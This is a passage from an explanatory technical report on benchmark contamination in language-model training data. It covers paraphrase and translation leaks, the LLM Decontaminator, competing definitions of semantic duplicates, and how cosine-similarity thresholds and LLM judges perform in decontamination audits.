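A strong language model reworded each item without changing its meaning, and a program then checked the pair for contamination. If the check found a match, the model tried again, up to a fixed number of attempts. For MMLU, the model was told to share no more than five consecutive words with the original and to avoid accidental matches, for example by replacing the commas in long numbers with spaces. For HumanEval, it was told to rename variables, swap one kind of loop for another, insert commands that do nothing and, where feasible, use a different algorithm. The HumanEval instructions also ruled out any shared run of 50 characters, the length OpenAI had used in its check for GPT-4.

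Yang and colleagues also translated MMLU into Chinese, and HumanEval's Python programs into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. The table gives the percentage scores of models with 13 billion parameters. Llama 2 was tested on MMLU and GSM8K, and CodeLlama, its programming version, on HumanEval.

| Trained on | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test items | 54.8 | 36.0 | 28.7 |
| Reworded items | 85.9 | 81.1 | 95.3 |
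| Translated items | 80.9 (Chinese) | 48.2 (C), 67.1 (all five languages) | Not tested |
| Original items | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval. The MMLU figures are for versions that reword both the question and the answer options. When only the question was reworded, the score was even higher, at 89.9 for English and 93.7 for Chinese.

These results show that a corpus can pass a 10-gram filter and still contain nearly everything a model needs to pass the test. But the models went through the reworded MMLU 16 times, whereas a real corpus might contain a paraphrase of an item once among trillions of tokens. The results also don't show how often the filter misses paraphrases that people write for ordinary reasons, because the rewriting program kept rewording each item until the filter missed it.

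### The LLM Decontaminator

Yang and colleagues then built a detector for reworded items, the LLM Decontaminator. For each benchmark item, it uses embeddings to find the k most similar training texts. A strong model such as GPT-4 labels each pair true if the training text might be a reworded version of the item and false otherwise. The method uses no cosine threshold, because the model judges the k nearest texts whatever their similarity scores. Each benchmark item needs k judgements however large the corpus is, so HumanEval's 164 items need 164 judgements when k = 1.

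To test it, they put together 200 pairs for each of three MMLU subjects, half of them an item with its reworded version and half of them random. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are real matches (precision) with the share of real matches that the detector flags (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The 10-gram rule scored 0 on both the reworded and the Chinese versions, which was guaranteed by how the team made them. The LLM Decontaminator scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Embeddings with a fixed threshold gave inconsistent results. One embedding model scored at least 0.93 on reworded algebra and sociology questions but 0.11 on reworded US history, where even unrelated questions resemble each other.

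This test was easier than real use because a random pair of exam questions is simple to reject. The hard pairs are near misses, such as the muffin problem with a new number, and the test included few, if any.

### What it found in public corpora

Yang and colleagues ran the tool on datasets that developers were using at the time. In small samples of three large public corpora, it found matches for 18.9% of HumanEval's items in The Stack, 15.9% in StarCoder-Data and 8.5% in RedPajama. It also found matches for 15.4% of the MATH test set in MathInstruct, a collection of worked mathematics problems, but for only 0.5% of MMLU in each of two instruction datasets. In a blog post on the work, Yang, Chiang and colleagues point out that StarCoder's developers had already removed files containing HumanEval's task descriptions or solutions.

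The percentages include copies as well as rewordings. All four MathInstruct examples in the paper repeat the test question word for word and add an instruction to write a program. The example from The Stack repeats a HumanEval task description in full. A good verbatim rule would have caught these, so the tool found some of the overlap only because the datasets had been filtered poorly or not at all.

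Other matches probably did not come from the benchmark. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, matched 21 HumanEval items. One of these items asks for a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, a common exercise in introductory programming courses. The OpenAI model could easily have written a matching exercise without having seen HumanEval.

MATH's test set overlaps with its own official training split. The test item "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" appears in the training split as "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The tool found 79 such test items, or 1.6% of the test set. A developer who uses the training split as intended therefore also trains on reworded test items.

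### From a copy to a shared topic

A judge that answers true or false must apply some standard for what counts as the same item. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) represents this standard as a function b(x, x′), which equals 1 if two texts count as the same instance and 0 if they don't, and leaves researchers to decide which texts do. In the general formula, b replaces the similarity function and the threshold is 1, so b alone determines what is close enough.

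The table lists the main candidates, roughly in order of how far their content is from the item's. The item is the muffin problem in every row except the one on programming languages.

| Relation to the item | Example of a training text | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The muffin problem, word for word | 36 |
| Paraphrase | Before noon a baker sells two dozen muffins, and after lunch he sells half that number. What is his total for the day? | 36 |
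| Translation | Une boulangerie vend 24 muffins le matin et deux fois moins l'après-midi. Combien en vend-elle ce jour-là ? | 36 |
| Another programming language | A C function for the volume of a sphere, where the item asks for one in Python | The same formula |
| More general problem | A shop sells m cakes in the morning and a fraction f of that number in the afternoon. What is its total? | m(1 + f) |
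| Changed instance | The muffin problem with 36 in place of 24 | 54 |
| Different story, same algorithm | A cyclist rides 80 km on Saturday and half as far on Sunday. How far does she ride in all? | 120 |
| Same topic | Most of the bakery's muffins sell before noon. | None |

Only the copy and the changed instance share an 8-gram with the item. A verbatim rule therefore flags the changed instance, which is near the bottom of the table, but misses every text between it and the copy.

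The sphere example is a real match that Spiesberger and colleagues found between an MBPP item and a C function in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Their judge classified the two as equivalent, although the C function is wrong. It multiplies by 4/3, but C discards the remainder when dividing whole numbers, so 4/3 becomes 1 and the result is a quarter too small. The same expression would be correct in Python. The judge's instructions were to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions, so such a match doesn't show that the corpus contains a correct answer.

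When one problem is more general than the other, it matters which one is in the training data. For example, one MBPP item is to check whether two lists share an element, and a training text has the task of finding all the shared elements. Finding them also shows whether there are any, so the training text covers the item, but the reverse isn't true. Cosine and Jaccard similarity are the same whichever text comes first, so neither can distinguish a training task that covers the item from one that the item covers. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' instructions for MBPP, a harder training task that includes the item counts as a match, but an easier one that the item includes does not.

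*Gym-Anything* (2026), which presents more than 10,000 computer-use tasks for training and testing AI agents, counts two tasks as overlapping if either one contains the other. An LLM judge rates pairs of tasks on an eight-point scale, where 1 means unrelated, 5 means the same task in other words, 7 means the first task is part of the second, and 8 means the second is part of the first. Pairs rated 4 or higher count as potential contamination. The procedure then links all such pairs and puts each linked group entirely in either the training set or the test set. A loose definition does little harm here because a false match only moves a task from one set to the other, whereas a false match removes data when developers clean a finished corpus.

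### Where three definitions draw the line

Yang and colleagues count a training text as a match for the item if it has the same meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues count it if learning to solve it is enough to solve the item. Xin counts it if it poses the same problem or reveals the solution to that particular problem. All three definitions include copies and paraphrases and exclude texts that only share the item's topic, but they differ on most cases in between.

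| Relation | Yang and colleagues | Spiesberger and colleagues | Xin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the wording of the label |
| Another programming language | Yes | Yes | Does not arise |
| More general problem | Unclear | Yes | No separate label |
| Changed instance | Left open | Yes, by the wording of the definition | No |
| Different story, same algorithm | No | Yes | No |

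Yang and colleagues' definition seems to exclude problems that are more general than the benchmark item, but their tool flagged one. The HumanEval item converts a number to a base below 10, and the matching function in RedPajama has digits for bases up to 16. Xin's reviewers had no label for a problem that includes the benchmark item. An earlier LLM judge, whose verdicts Xin evaluated, did have one, and the cleaning rule based on that judge treated such problems as contamination.

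The three papers differ most clearly on problems that match except for their names and numbers. Yang and colleagues found such a pair in GSM8K. In the test item, Emil is 19, and at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training item, Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's current ages, which is 50 for Emil's problem and 47 for Diane's. Yang and colleagues worry that a model trained on such pairs will memorise the pattern of the solution and do poorly on anything else, but they leave open whether the two problems count as the same item. Xin would keep Diane's problem in the corpus. Spiesberger and colleagues' definition makes it a duplicate, because anyone who can solve it can also solve Emil's.

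This disagreement comes partly from the different kinds of benchmark. Xin studied mathematics problems, where the answer is a number and a changed instance has a different answer. Spiesberger and colleagues searched mainly for programming problems, where the answer is a method that has to work for any input. A training text that describes the method therefore contains the answer to a programming item, but for a mathematics item it contains only a way to find the answer.

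Whether a text is "enough to solve the item" also depends on which model is solving it. One MBPP item asks for the largest excess of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a string of binary digits. Spiesberger and colleagues' pipeline matched it with the well-known exercise of finding the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the item becomes a special case of the exercise. But a model has to notice this, which is arguably the hard part. The exercise isn't enough for a weak model, but a chapter on algorithms might be enough for a sufficiently strong one, and then almost any textbook would count as contamination.

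In practice, Spiesberger and colleagues sometimes applied an even looser test. For Codeforces, a benchmark of competition programming problems, their final judge had to decide whether the training problem gives significant insight needed for a major part of the benchmark problem, even if that insight isn't enough to solve it.

In their classification of 2,350 matched pairs, copies, paraphrases and translations into another human or programming language made up only 27% of the Codeforces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. Problems with a different statement but the same algorithm were the largest group, at 63% and 43%. More general problems accounted for another 8% and 23%. The rest were complementary tasks, such as keeping the odd numbers in a list instead of the even ones. A researcher who counted only copies, paraphrases and translations as the same item would therefore reject about 70% of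 the matches. The number of affected benchmark items would probably fall by less, because many items have several matches.

*IronLLM* counts a fine-tuning example as contamination only if it matches the benchmark item in both meaning and evaluation target, the thing the question asks for. It excludes related examples that were constructed independently. This fits the ordinary idea of a leak but, like the Olmo team's idea of derivation, depends on the texts' history.

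### Contamination across languages

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, tested whether training on a translated item helps a model answer the original. They translated three multiple-choice benchmarks into Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. They then trained LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B on one translated test set at a time, for 36 passes each, and tested them on the English original.

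| Benchmark and model | Before | After, lowest of seven languages | After, highest of seven languages | After training on the English original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA3-8B | 63.8% | 65.3% (German) | 80.6% (Spanish) | 98.0% |
| MMLU, Qwen1.5-7B | 60.1% | 62.0% (Korean) | 77.5% (Spanish) | 97.9% |
| MathQA, LLaMA3-8B | 42.0% | 81.7% (Korean) | 95.1% (French) | 97.8% |
| MathQA, Qwen1.5-7B | 39.0% | 77.0% (Japanese) | 90.4% (French) | 95.6% |
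| ARC-Challenge, LLaMA3-8B | 60.8% | 46.2% (Korean) | 79.9% (Italian) | 91.6% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen1.5-7B | 64.2% | 52.6% (Korean) | 84.0% (Chinese) | 97.0% |

The gains were largest on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions whose answer options are mostly numerals. Translation leaves numerals unchanged, so the models had in effect seen many of the answers in their original form. On MMLU, the gains ranged from under 2 points to more than 17. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, scores fell in 7 of the 14 cases. Yao and colleagues suspect that poor translations by LLaMA3-8B caused the drops.

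European languages generally helped more than Asian ones, perhaps because they share more word fragments with English. But German gave LLaMA3-8B its smallest gain on MMLU, and Chinese gave Qwen1.5-7B by far its largest gain on ARC-Challenge.

A definition that counts every translation as contamination would flag some texts that raised the score by 50 points and others that lowered it. This is no reason to exclude translations, since a poor copy of a test item is still a copy, but two texts with the same content may affect a given model very differently. Both models were small, and as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the amount of contaminated text was far above what a real corpus would contain.

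Yao and colleagues conclude that contamination should be defined by what a model learns, not by overlap in wording between the test and the corpus. They count a model as contaminated if it has acquired knowledge of the test data that doesn't generalise, whether from the original text or from a translation, paraphrase or summary.

### The argument for counting reworded items

The case for treating semantic duplicates as contamination has two premises and a conclusion.

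1. A benchmark score should show how well a model does on problems it has not seen.
2. A model that has trained on a reworded version of an item has seen that problem.
3. So the reworded version contaminates the item, just as a copy would.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a view that rejects the first premise. On this view, developers no longer need models that can handle unfamiliar problems, because they can include all common tasks in the training data. If a model has practised everything its users will ask for, it hardly matters that it has seen the test. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate goal, but think anyone who adopts it should say so, because readers usually take a benchmark score as evidence of how a model handles new problems. They also doubt that even perfect coverage of familiar tasks would be equivalent to handling unfamiliar ones.

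The second premise is plausible for a close paraphrase, and the experiments with reworded test sets support it. But an experiment by Palavalli and colleagues suggests that a model may benefit from a test item without learning anything specific to it. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on altered versions of test sets for summarising and answering questions. For each of these models, they trained a comparison model on the same number of examples from the same source that were not in the test. The comparison models mostly did about as well, so the benefit seems to have come from practice with that kind of material. Contamination affects bigger models more, but Spiesberger and colleagues found something similar in 2026 with MuSR's murder mysteries, where training on reworded versions of half the items helped just as much with the other half.

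That result could mean that the reworded items taught the model a real skill, so nothing leaked. It could also mean that the model learned patterns specific to one benchmark, which would raise its score on every item without making it better at solving mysteries.

A training corpus can contain reworded benchmark items without making the benchmark score misleading. Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems it has seen in different wording and 50% of the rest, and its corpus contains reworded versions of 40% of a benchmark's items. The model scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%. If the corpus also covers 40% of the problems users pose, the model will solve 66% of those too, and the score predicts its performance accurately. If the corpus covers only 10% of users' problems, the model will solve 54% of them, and the score is 12 points too high.

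So a semantic duplicate makes a score a bad forecast only if the corpus covers the benchmark better than it covers the field. Basic exercises such as adding the numbers from 1 to n may well be as common in the field as in the benchmark. Someone who wants to know how well the model reasons on unfamiliar problems would still object to the 66%, since the model scores only 50% on those. The calculation doesn't settle which of these quantities a benchmark should measure.

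### Facts have to come from somewhere

The argument is weakest for questions of fact. One MMLU item asks, "What type of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich?" The answer, corned beef, can't be worked out by reasoning, so a model can know it only if some training text contained it. If any text with the same information as the item counts as a semantic duplicate, every factual question that a model answers from knowledge is contaminated.

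Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 four-option questions about a field, the training corpus contains the answers to 700 of them, and the model has learned all 700. It guesses on the other 300 and gets a quarter right, so it scores 77.5% overall. A definition that flags every item whose answer is in the corpus leaves 300 clean items, on which the model scores 25%. The estimated gain from contamination would be 52.5 points, even though all of it comes from the model having learned the subject.

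Palavalli and colleagues avoid this result by treating such knowledge as legitimate. They point out that a closed-book test presupposes that the model learned the material in training. They also allow a general grasp of language and practice on related datasets. But if a test asks for a summary of a book, they count even a different summary of that book in the training data as contamination. A plot summary on an encyclopedia page would therefore contaminate a summarising test but not a literature quiz.

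### Stating a fact and posing the question

One reply to the objection is that a text can state a fact without posing the question. An encyclopedia article on sandwiches, written without MMLU in mind, mentions corned beef along with hundreds of other facts, most of which no benchmark tests. A web page of quiz questions copied from MMLU covers only facts that the test samples. In the example above, suppose the corpus also contains a page with 200 of the 1,000 questions and their answers, chosen at random. The model has now learned the answers to about 760 items and scores 82%, although it has learned hardly anything more about the field as a whole. Those extra 4.5 points are leakage, and the other 77.5 are a fair measure of its knowledge.

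The match that Yang and colleagues found for the Reuben question contains an encyclopedic description of the sandwich, followed by the question "What is the meat in a reuben sandwich?" On this view, the description alone would be harmless, but the question makes the match a duplicate. Xin's label for exposed solutions similarly requires information specific to the benchmark item.

The distinction is less clear in other cases. One MMLU question is what "nuclear family" means, with four definitions to choose from. Yang and colleagues' tool matched it with a training example made up of a request to define the term and a definition. The two share a question, but a developer could generate the same request for every entry in a sociology glossary. Spiesberger and colleagues note that developers now often produce reworded training data deliberately and on a large scale. If a developer turned a whole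 encyclopedia into questions and answers, the corpus would contain versions of many benchmark questions without being skewed towards the benchmark.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, propose asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. They call it direct contamination when an item reached the corpus in any form, including a paraphrase or translation, because privacy would have prevented that. The encyclopedia article would exist anyway, so they put source material of this kind in a separate category, derivative contamination. They also give new items built on a familiar template their own category.

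This test works well for copied quizzes, but coincidences are difficult for it, as the Quora version of the base-b problem was for the idea of derivation. If CodeAlpaca's exercise on the sum from 1 to n arose independently, it doesn't count as direct contamination, even though an identical exercise adapted from HumanEval would.

### The ability that a score is supposed to show

Angulo and colleagues also argue, more generally, that earlier access to information is contamination only if it lets the model reach the score by some route other than the ability the evaluator claims to measure. One of their examples is a private clinical genomics benchmark built from published case reports. Training on those reports spoils the test if the claim is that the model can work out which gene caused a patient's illness, but it is appropriate if the claim is that the model knows the medical literature.

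This resolves the Reuben sandwich example, provided that MMLU is a test of knowledge. It also means that to define contamination, the evaluator must specify the ability being tested as well as a similarity function and a threshold. Developers who publish an MMLU score seldom specify that ability.

The same issue arises with methods, which, like facts, often have to be known already. The Python item on the volume of a sphere is written as a programming task but tests a fact, since a programmer who doesn't know the formula would need calculus to derive it. Spiesberger and colleagues found a semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem. That is roughly what one would expect from any corpus that teaches programming, because the tasks are so basic.

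All the tasks in *DatalogBench* (2026), a test of writing programs in the logic-based query language Datalog, come from public sources, so none is certain to be new to a model. Some require standard constructions, such as finding every point that can be reached from another by following links. *DatalogBench* argues that knowing how to write these is ordinary competence, and that a benchmark that penalised it would measure the wrong thing. It therefore doesn't divide its items into exposed and clean ones, but it does compare tasks from one source, which contamination should have helped less, with all the others. Models did 2.5 points better on the tasks from that source, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −10.9 to 15.4 points, so exposure could still have a substantial effect.

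A developer can reasonably defend overlap between training text and a benchmark of routine programming by arguing that the model should know standard constructions. That defence is weak for a benchmark like Codeforces, whose problems are supposed to require a new idea. If the developer uses the same score as evidence of both abilities, a training text that teaches the algorithm is legitimate preparation for the first claim and contamination for the second.

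## Measuring semantic overlap with embeddings and judges

An n-gram overlap score of 0.7 means that 70% of an item's word sequences occur in the corpus, which a reader can check by hand. Cosine similarity between embeddings is harder to interpret, because the same value can indicate different degrees of similarity depending on the embedding model, the subject and the length of the texts. Developers who use cosine similarity to find paraphrases therefore have to work out what a given value means for their own data before they can choose a threshold.

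### What moves the scale

The right similarity threshold depends most obviously on the embedding model. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), which searches program code for functions that engineers could reuse, reports that 0.71 is already a strong match for one small model, BGE-small. Another, E5-small, scores most pairs of different texts near 0.85 and needs a threshold of about 0.92 to work equally well. A shared threshold of 0.85 would miss true matches with BGE-small and accept many false ones with E5-small.

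That work addresses this by calibrating the threshold separately for each model. The program tries 200 thresholds and keeps the highest one that still yields the maximum number of pairs passing four other checks for hardware compatibility. The resulting thresholds differed between models by a factor of 1.73. This method needs no human labels, but it needs a second test independent of cosine similarity, which searches for contamination seldom have.

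People often pick a round number as the similarity threshold. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) inspected 11 candidate programs and found that 9 compared a cosine with a constant, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. One widely used toolkit treats 0.8 as evidence that an answer is correct, and another treats 0.95 as evidence that a document is redundant. Contamination checks also use such cut-offs. *Optimsyn* used 0.85 with the embedding model NV-Embed-v2 and no judge, and its contamination scores were 0.009 or lower on every benchmark. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how NV-Embed-v2 scores paraphrases. For Olmo 3's data, Spiesberger and colleagues put the practical threshold at only 0.5 to 0.6.

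The right similarity threshold depends on the subject, because texts in a narrow field resemble one another even without contamination. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a cybersecurity model from Cisco. Its developers first considered pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.75 or more, then raised the threshold to 0.8 because security texts share so much vocabulary. In one pair above 0.75, the benchmark question was about the security risk of comparing strings with the "==" operator, and the training example was about the difference between "==" and "===" in JavaScript.

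Even with the higher limit, an LLM judge was needed to tell real overlap from false matches. Embeddings matched 90.6% of GSM8K's items with something in OpenOrca, a public instruction dataset, but the judge upheld matches for only 0.8%. Embeddings also matched 91.5% of the items in CTI-RCM, a test of tracing software flaws to their causes, with something in the dataset Primus-Reasoning. The judge upheld 74.9% of these, and Primus-Reasoning's makers had disclosed that it contained items from that family of tests. The two embedding figures are almost identical, although only one dataset contained the benchmark it was compared with. The developers say the judge checked only a subset of the matches, so its percentages may be somewhat low, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

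Length has a less visible effect. Suppose that the embedding of a passage is simply the average of the embeddings of its parts, that these all have the same length as vectors, and that everything around a copied item is unrelated to it, with a cosine of 0. If the item fills a share a of the passage, the cosine between them is

a / √(a² + (1 − a)²).

An item that fills half of the passage then scores 0.71, and one that fills a quarter scores 0.32. The muffin item, at 115 bytes in a 512-byte window, would score about 0.28 even if it were copied perfectly. Surrounding text dilutes a match in real embeddings too, but the drop is smaller because real embeddings are not averages and unrelated texts rarely score as low as 0. Splitting documents into windows limits the dilution, but it also gives a long document more windows that could score high by accident.

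The hardest problem for mathematics and science is that exercises built on one template have similar embeddings. The muffin problem with 36 in place of 24 differs from the original item by one number, and an embedding mostly records what a text is about. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) searched a public science dataset for problems from six physics benchmarks and found 4,846 pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. An LLM judge confirmed 134 of them (2.8%) as close duplicates and classed the rest as different problems on the same topic. The judge confirmed every pair at 0.95 or above, but only 1.5% of those just above 0.85. In a separate sample of training problems, lowering the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the detected leak rate from 4.7% to 27.1%.

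### Eight cleaning policies checked by hand

Xin's audit is the most careful test so far of what a cosine cut-off removes. It covers the sixteen mathematics corpora described earlier and six benchmarks with 1,949 items in total: MATH-500, GSM8K, the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME exams, and a 2023 American Mathematics Competitions set. An existing pipeline had compared every training problem with every benchmark item and kept 21,796 candidate pairs. It kept a pair if the two texts were identical after normalisation, shared enough wording, or had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 under the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

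Xin then defined eight policies for removing training problems:

- The exact policy removes only problems that are identical or nearly identical to an item after normalisation.
- The lexical policy adds problems that contain at least half of an item's 13-grams or have an estimated Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7.
- Five cosine policies add to the lexical policy every problem at or above 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.98.
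- The judge-assisted policy removes exact matches and pairs in which an LLM judge found the same problem or a training problem that includes the item. For pairs that the judge had not seen, it requires either very high overlap in wording or a cosine of at least 0.95 together with the same final answer.

Two reviewers labelled 594 of the candidate pairs without seeing any scores, the policies' decisions or each other's labels. A pair counted as contamination only if it was labelled as the same problem or as an exposed solution. Xin used 448 of the pairs for calibration and held out the other 146. The held-out pairs came from three corpora, and neither those corpora nor the pairs' benchmark questions appeared in the calibration set. The table gives each policy's precision (the share of its matches that were contamination) and recall (the share of contamination it caught), weighted to represent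 the whole pool of candidate pairs. The last column comes from a separate review of 80 training problems.

| Policy | Held-out precision | Held-out recall | Calibration precision | Calibration recall | Wrong removals in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.09 | None removed |
| Lexical | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1 of 4 |
| Cosine 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 52 of 59 |
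| Cosine 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 19 of 25 |
| Cosine 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 3 of 7 |
| Cosine 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Cosine 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1 of 4 |
| Judge-assisted | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 of 6 |

On the held-out pairs, a similarity cut-off of 0.80 finds nearly all the contamination, but more than five of every six pairs it flags are harmless. At 0.95, most flagged pairs are contaminated, but the cut-off misses more than a third of the contamination. No cut-off reaches 0.90 on both precision and recall. The judge-assisted policy easily reaches 0.90 on both, because a judge can detect when two problems built from the same template have different answers.

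Before seeing any labels, Xin had planned to choose the lowest cosine cut-off with a precision of at least 0.90 on the calibration pairs, counting every uncertain pair as an error. The highest precision any cut-off reached was 0.21. The design of the policies made the target unreachable, because each cosine policy also removes whatever the lexical policy removes. On the calibration data, the lexical policy alone produced a weighted total of 285 false matches, and Xin's figures imply about 235 true matches in the same data. Even a perfect cosine test, which found all 235 and added no errors, would have had a precision of 235/(235 + 285), or about 0.45.

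Among the pairs that cosine similarity matched at a cut-off of 0.95 but the lexical policy did not, about 96% were contamination on the held-out data, against about 33% on the calibration data. Only the corpora and the benchmark questions differed between the two tests; the embedding model, subject and cut-off were the same. The samples are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a developer who had tuned the cut-off on one set of corpora would have been badly misled about the other.

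Yang's judge, by contrast, accepted every physics pair at 0.95 or above. The two studies used different embedding models and different definitions of a true match, and precision depends on that definition. Yang's judge counts a problem with new numbers as a close duplicate, while Xin's reviewers gave such problems a label that does not count as contamination.

A training problem may be a copy of one benchmark item and harmlessly resemble another, so one harmless pair doesn't prove that removing the problem was a mistake. Xin therefore took up to five training problems from each corpus, 80 in total, and had the reviewers label every candidate pair for each problem. A removal counted as wrong only if all the problem's pairs were harmless. At a threshold of 0.80, the policy removed 59 of the 80 problems. Of these removals, 52 were wrong, 2 were unclear and 5 were right.

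How much wrong matches matter depends on what they are used for. The 0.80 cut-off removes 16,067 problems from the full corpora, about twelve times as many as the judge-assisted policy's 1,314, but still under 1% of the total. A developer who wants a trustworthy score above all might accept that loss. The discarded problems are the ones most like the benchmark, so they may be unusually useful for training, but Xin trained no models, so the audit doesn't measure the effect of losing them. Wrong matches are a bigger problem for an evaluator, because a contamination rate based on the 0.80 matches would mostly count problems that the benchmark does not contain.

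The recall figures cover only contamination that the pipeline had already placed in the pool, and a pair with a cosine below 0.80 could enter the pool only through shared wording. A recall of 0.99 at a threshold of 0.80 is therefore nearly guaranteed by how the pool was built. A thorough paraphrase that scored 0.78 would not appear in the audit, and the judge-assisted policy would also miss it.

The audit is also weak evidence that the judge-assisted policy has a low error rate. The policy had no confirmed errors, but it removed only 6 of the 80 sampled problems, and one of those cases stayed unresolved. Counting uncertain pairs as errors lowers its precision to 0.94 on the held-out pairs and to 0.81 on the calibration pairs, where it too would have missed the 0.90 target. A single author conducted the audit with one pair of reviewers, and it covers only mathematics in English.

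### A cut-off fitted to human labels

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* shows how different the right similarity threshold can be in another setting. The paper examines whether an AI fact-checker has to look for evidence or can rely on what its underlying model learned in training. It uses 901 claims that professional fact-checkers reviewed in the last quarter of 2025. One was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The fact-check was recent, but the event took place in Scarborough in 2022, and models could describe it from their training data.

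They did not search a training corpus. Instead, they asked each model to write a fact-checking article without looking anything up, and used another model to extract the statements of evidence from that article and from the human one. They then paired the two sets of statements one to one so as to make the total similarity as high as possible. The contamination score is

s = (total similarity of the paired statements) / (number of statements in the human article).

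If the human article relies on three statements and the model produces only two, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to their matches, the missing statement counts as 0 and s is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.5.

The researchers measured similarity in three ways. The first was METEOR, a word-overlap measure from machine translation, with a threshold of 0.25. The other two were cosine similarities from small embedding models by Google and Alibaba, with a threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had fitted to human labels. The table shows the share of all 901 claims that each measure flagged.

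| Model tested | METEOR | Google embeddings | Alibaba embeddings | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.3% | 38.6% | 38.5% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 32.5% | 42.6% | 36.4% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 28.4% | 49.1% | 47.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 26.0% | 44.5% | 40.7% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.2% | 46.0% | 41.6% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 35.2% | 55.9% | 50.9% | 29.3% |

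The embeddings flag more claims than METEOR for every model. The researchers conclude, plausibly, that models have often learned the evidence but phrase it differently. But the measures rank the models differently by how badly they are affected. GPT-4o-Mini has the second-highest share of flagged claims by METEOR and the lowest by Alibaba's embeddings.

A small change in the 0.6 threshold could also reclassify a large number of claims and shift the embedding shares, because many claims probably score close to it. The average score per model ranges from 0.53 to just over 0.60. The threshold was also only the best available compromise, since both embedding measures still disagreed with many of the human labels.

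These differences determine how much of the benchmark is left. When the researchers kept only claims that were clean for all six models, METEOR left 387 of the 901, Google's embeddings 218 and Alibaba's 245. Only 154 claims were clean by all three measures, and the researchers used those for their final comparison of models.

This fact-checking study uses Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the same embedding model that produced Xin's scores. Its best cut-off for news claims was about 0.6, but for mathematics problems even a cut-off of 0.80 flagged more than five harmless pairs for every real one. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from how each study used it. Statements about named people, places and dates differ from one another far more than exercises built on a shared template do. The fact-checking score averages over a set of paired statements, whereas Xin's compares two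 whole problems. The fact-checking labellers judged whether a model already knew the evidence, while Xin's judged whether two problems were the same. A developer who borrows a cut-off from either study would need to match that study's type of text, scoring method and labelling question, as well as its embedding model.

### Wide retrieval, then a judge

Many developers now use cosine similarity only to select pairs, and an LLM judge decides which of them are contaminated. They set a low cut-off because contaminated pairs that fall below it never reach the judge. Most of the selected pairs will be harmless, but checking them only takes extra calls to the judge. The LLM Decontaminator of 2023 worked in roughly this way, although it had no cut-off.

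*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, from October 2026, describes a large pipeline of this kind, which Nvidia used to check the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data for two models against 30 benchmarks. The pipeline reduces each training sample to its problem statement and removes boilerplate that recurs across the dataset, since shared instructions would make unrelated samples look alike. It then computes the n-gram and embedding signals described earlier. For each benchmark question, it shortlists the 20 samples with the best combined score, plus the top two on each signal.

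Shortlisted pairs go to the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, if their cosine similarity is at least 0.75 or they share at least half of the question's n-grams. The judge classified about 3% of these pairs as severely contaminated. If the developers had removed every pair that met either threshold, about 97% of the removals would have been wrong by their own standard.

The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, 14,793 from the fine-tuning data and 5,878 from the reinforcement learning data. These samples made up about 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total. More than two thirds of these questions came from MMLU-Pro. The pipeline also found matches for a quarter of MATH-500 and about 15% each of IFBench, which tests following instructions, and KernelBench, which tests writing code for graphics processors. Eight benchmarks, mostly recent ones, had no matches.

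Any search for shared wording would have missed some of the removed samples. Several MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese translation, and some of these asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Other samples were easier to recognise. For example, tasks from Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, appeared almost word for word with different file paths.

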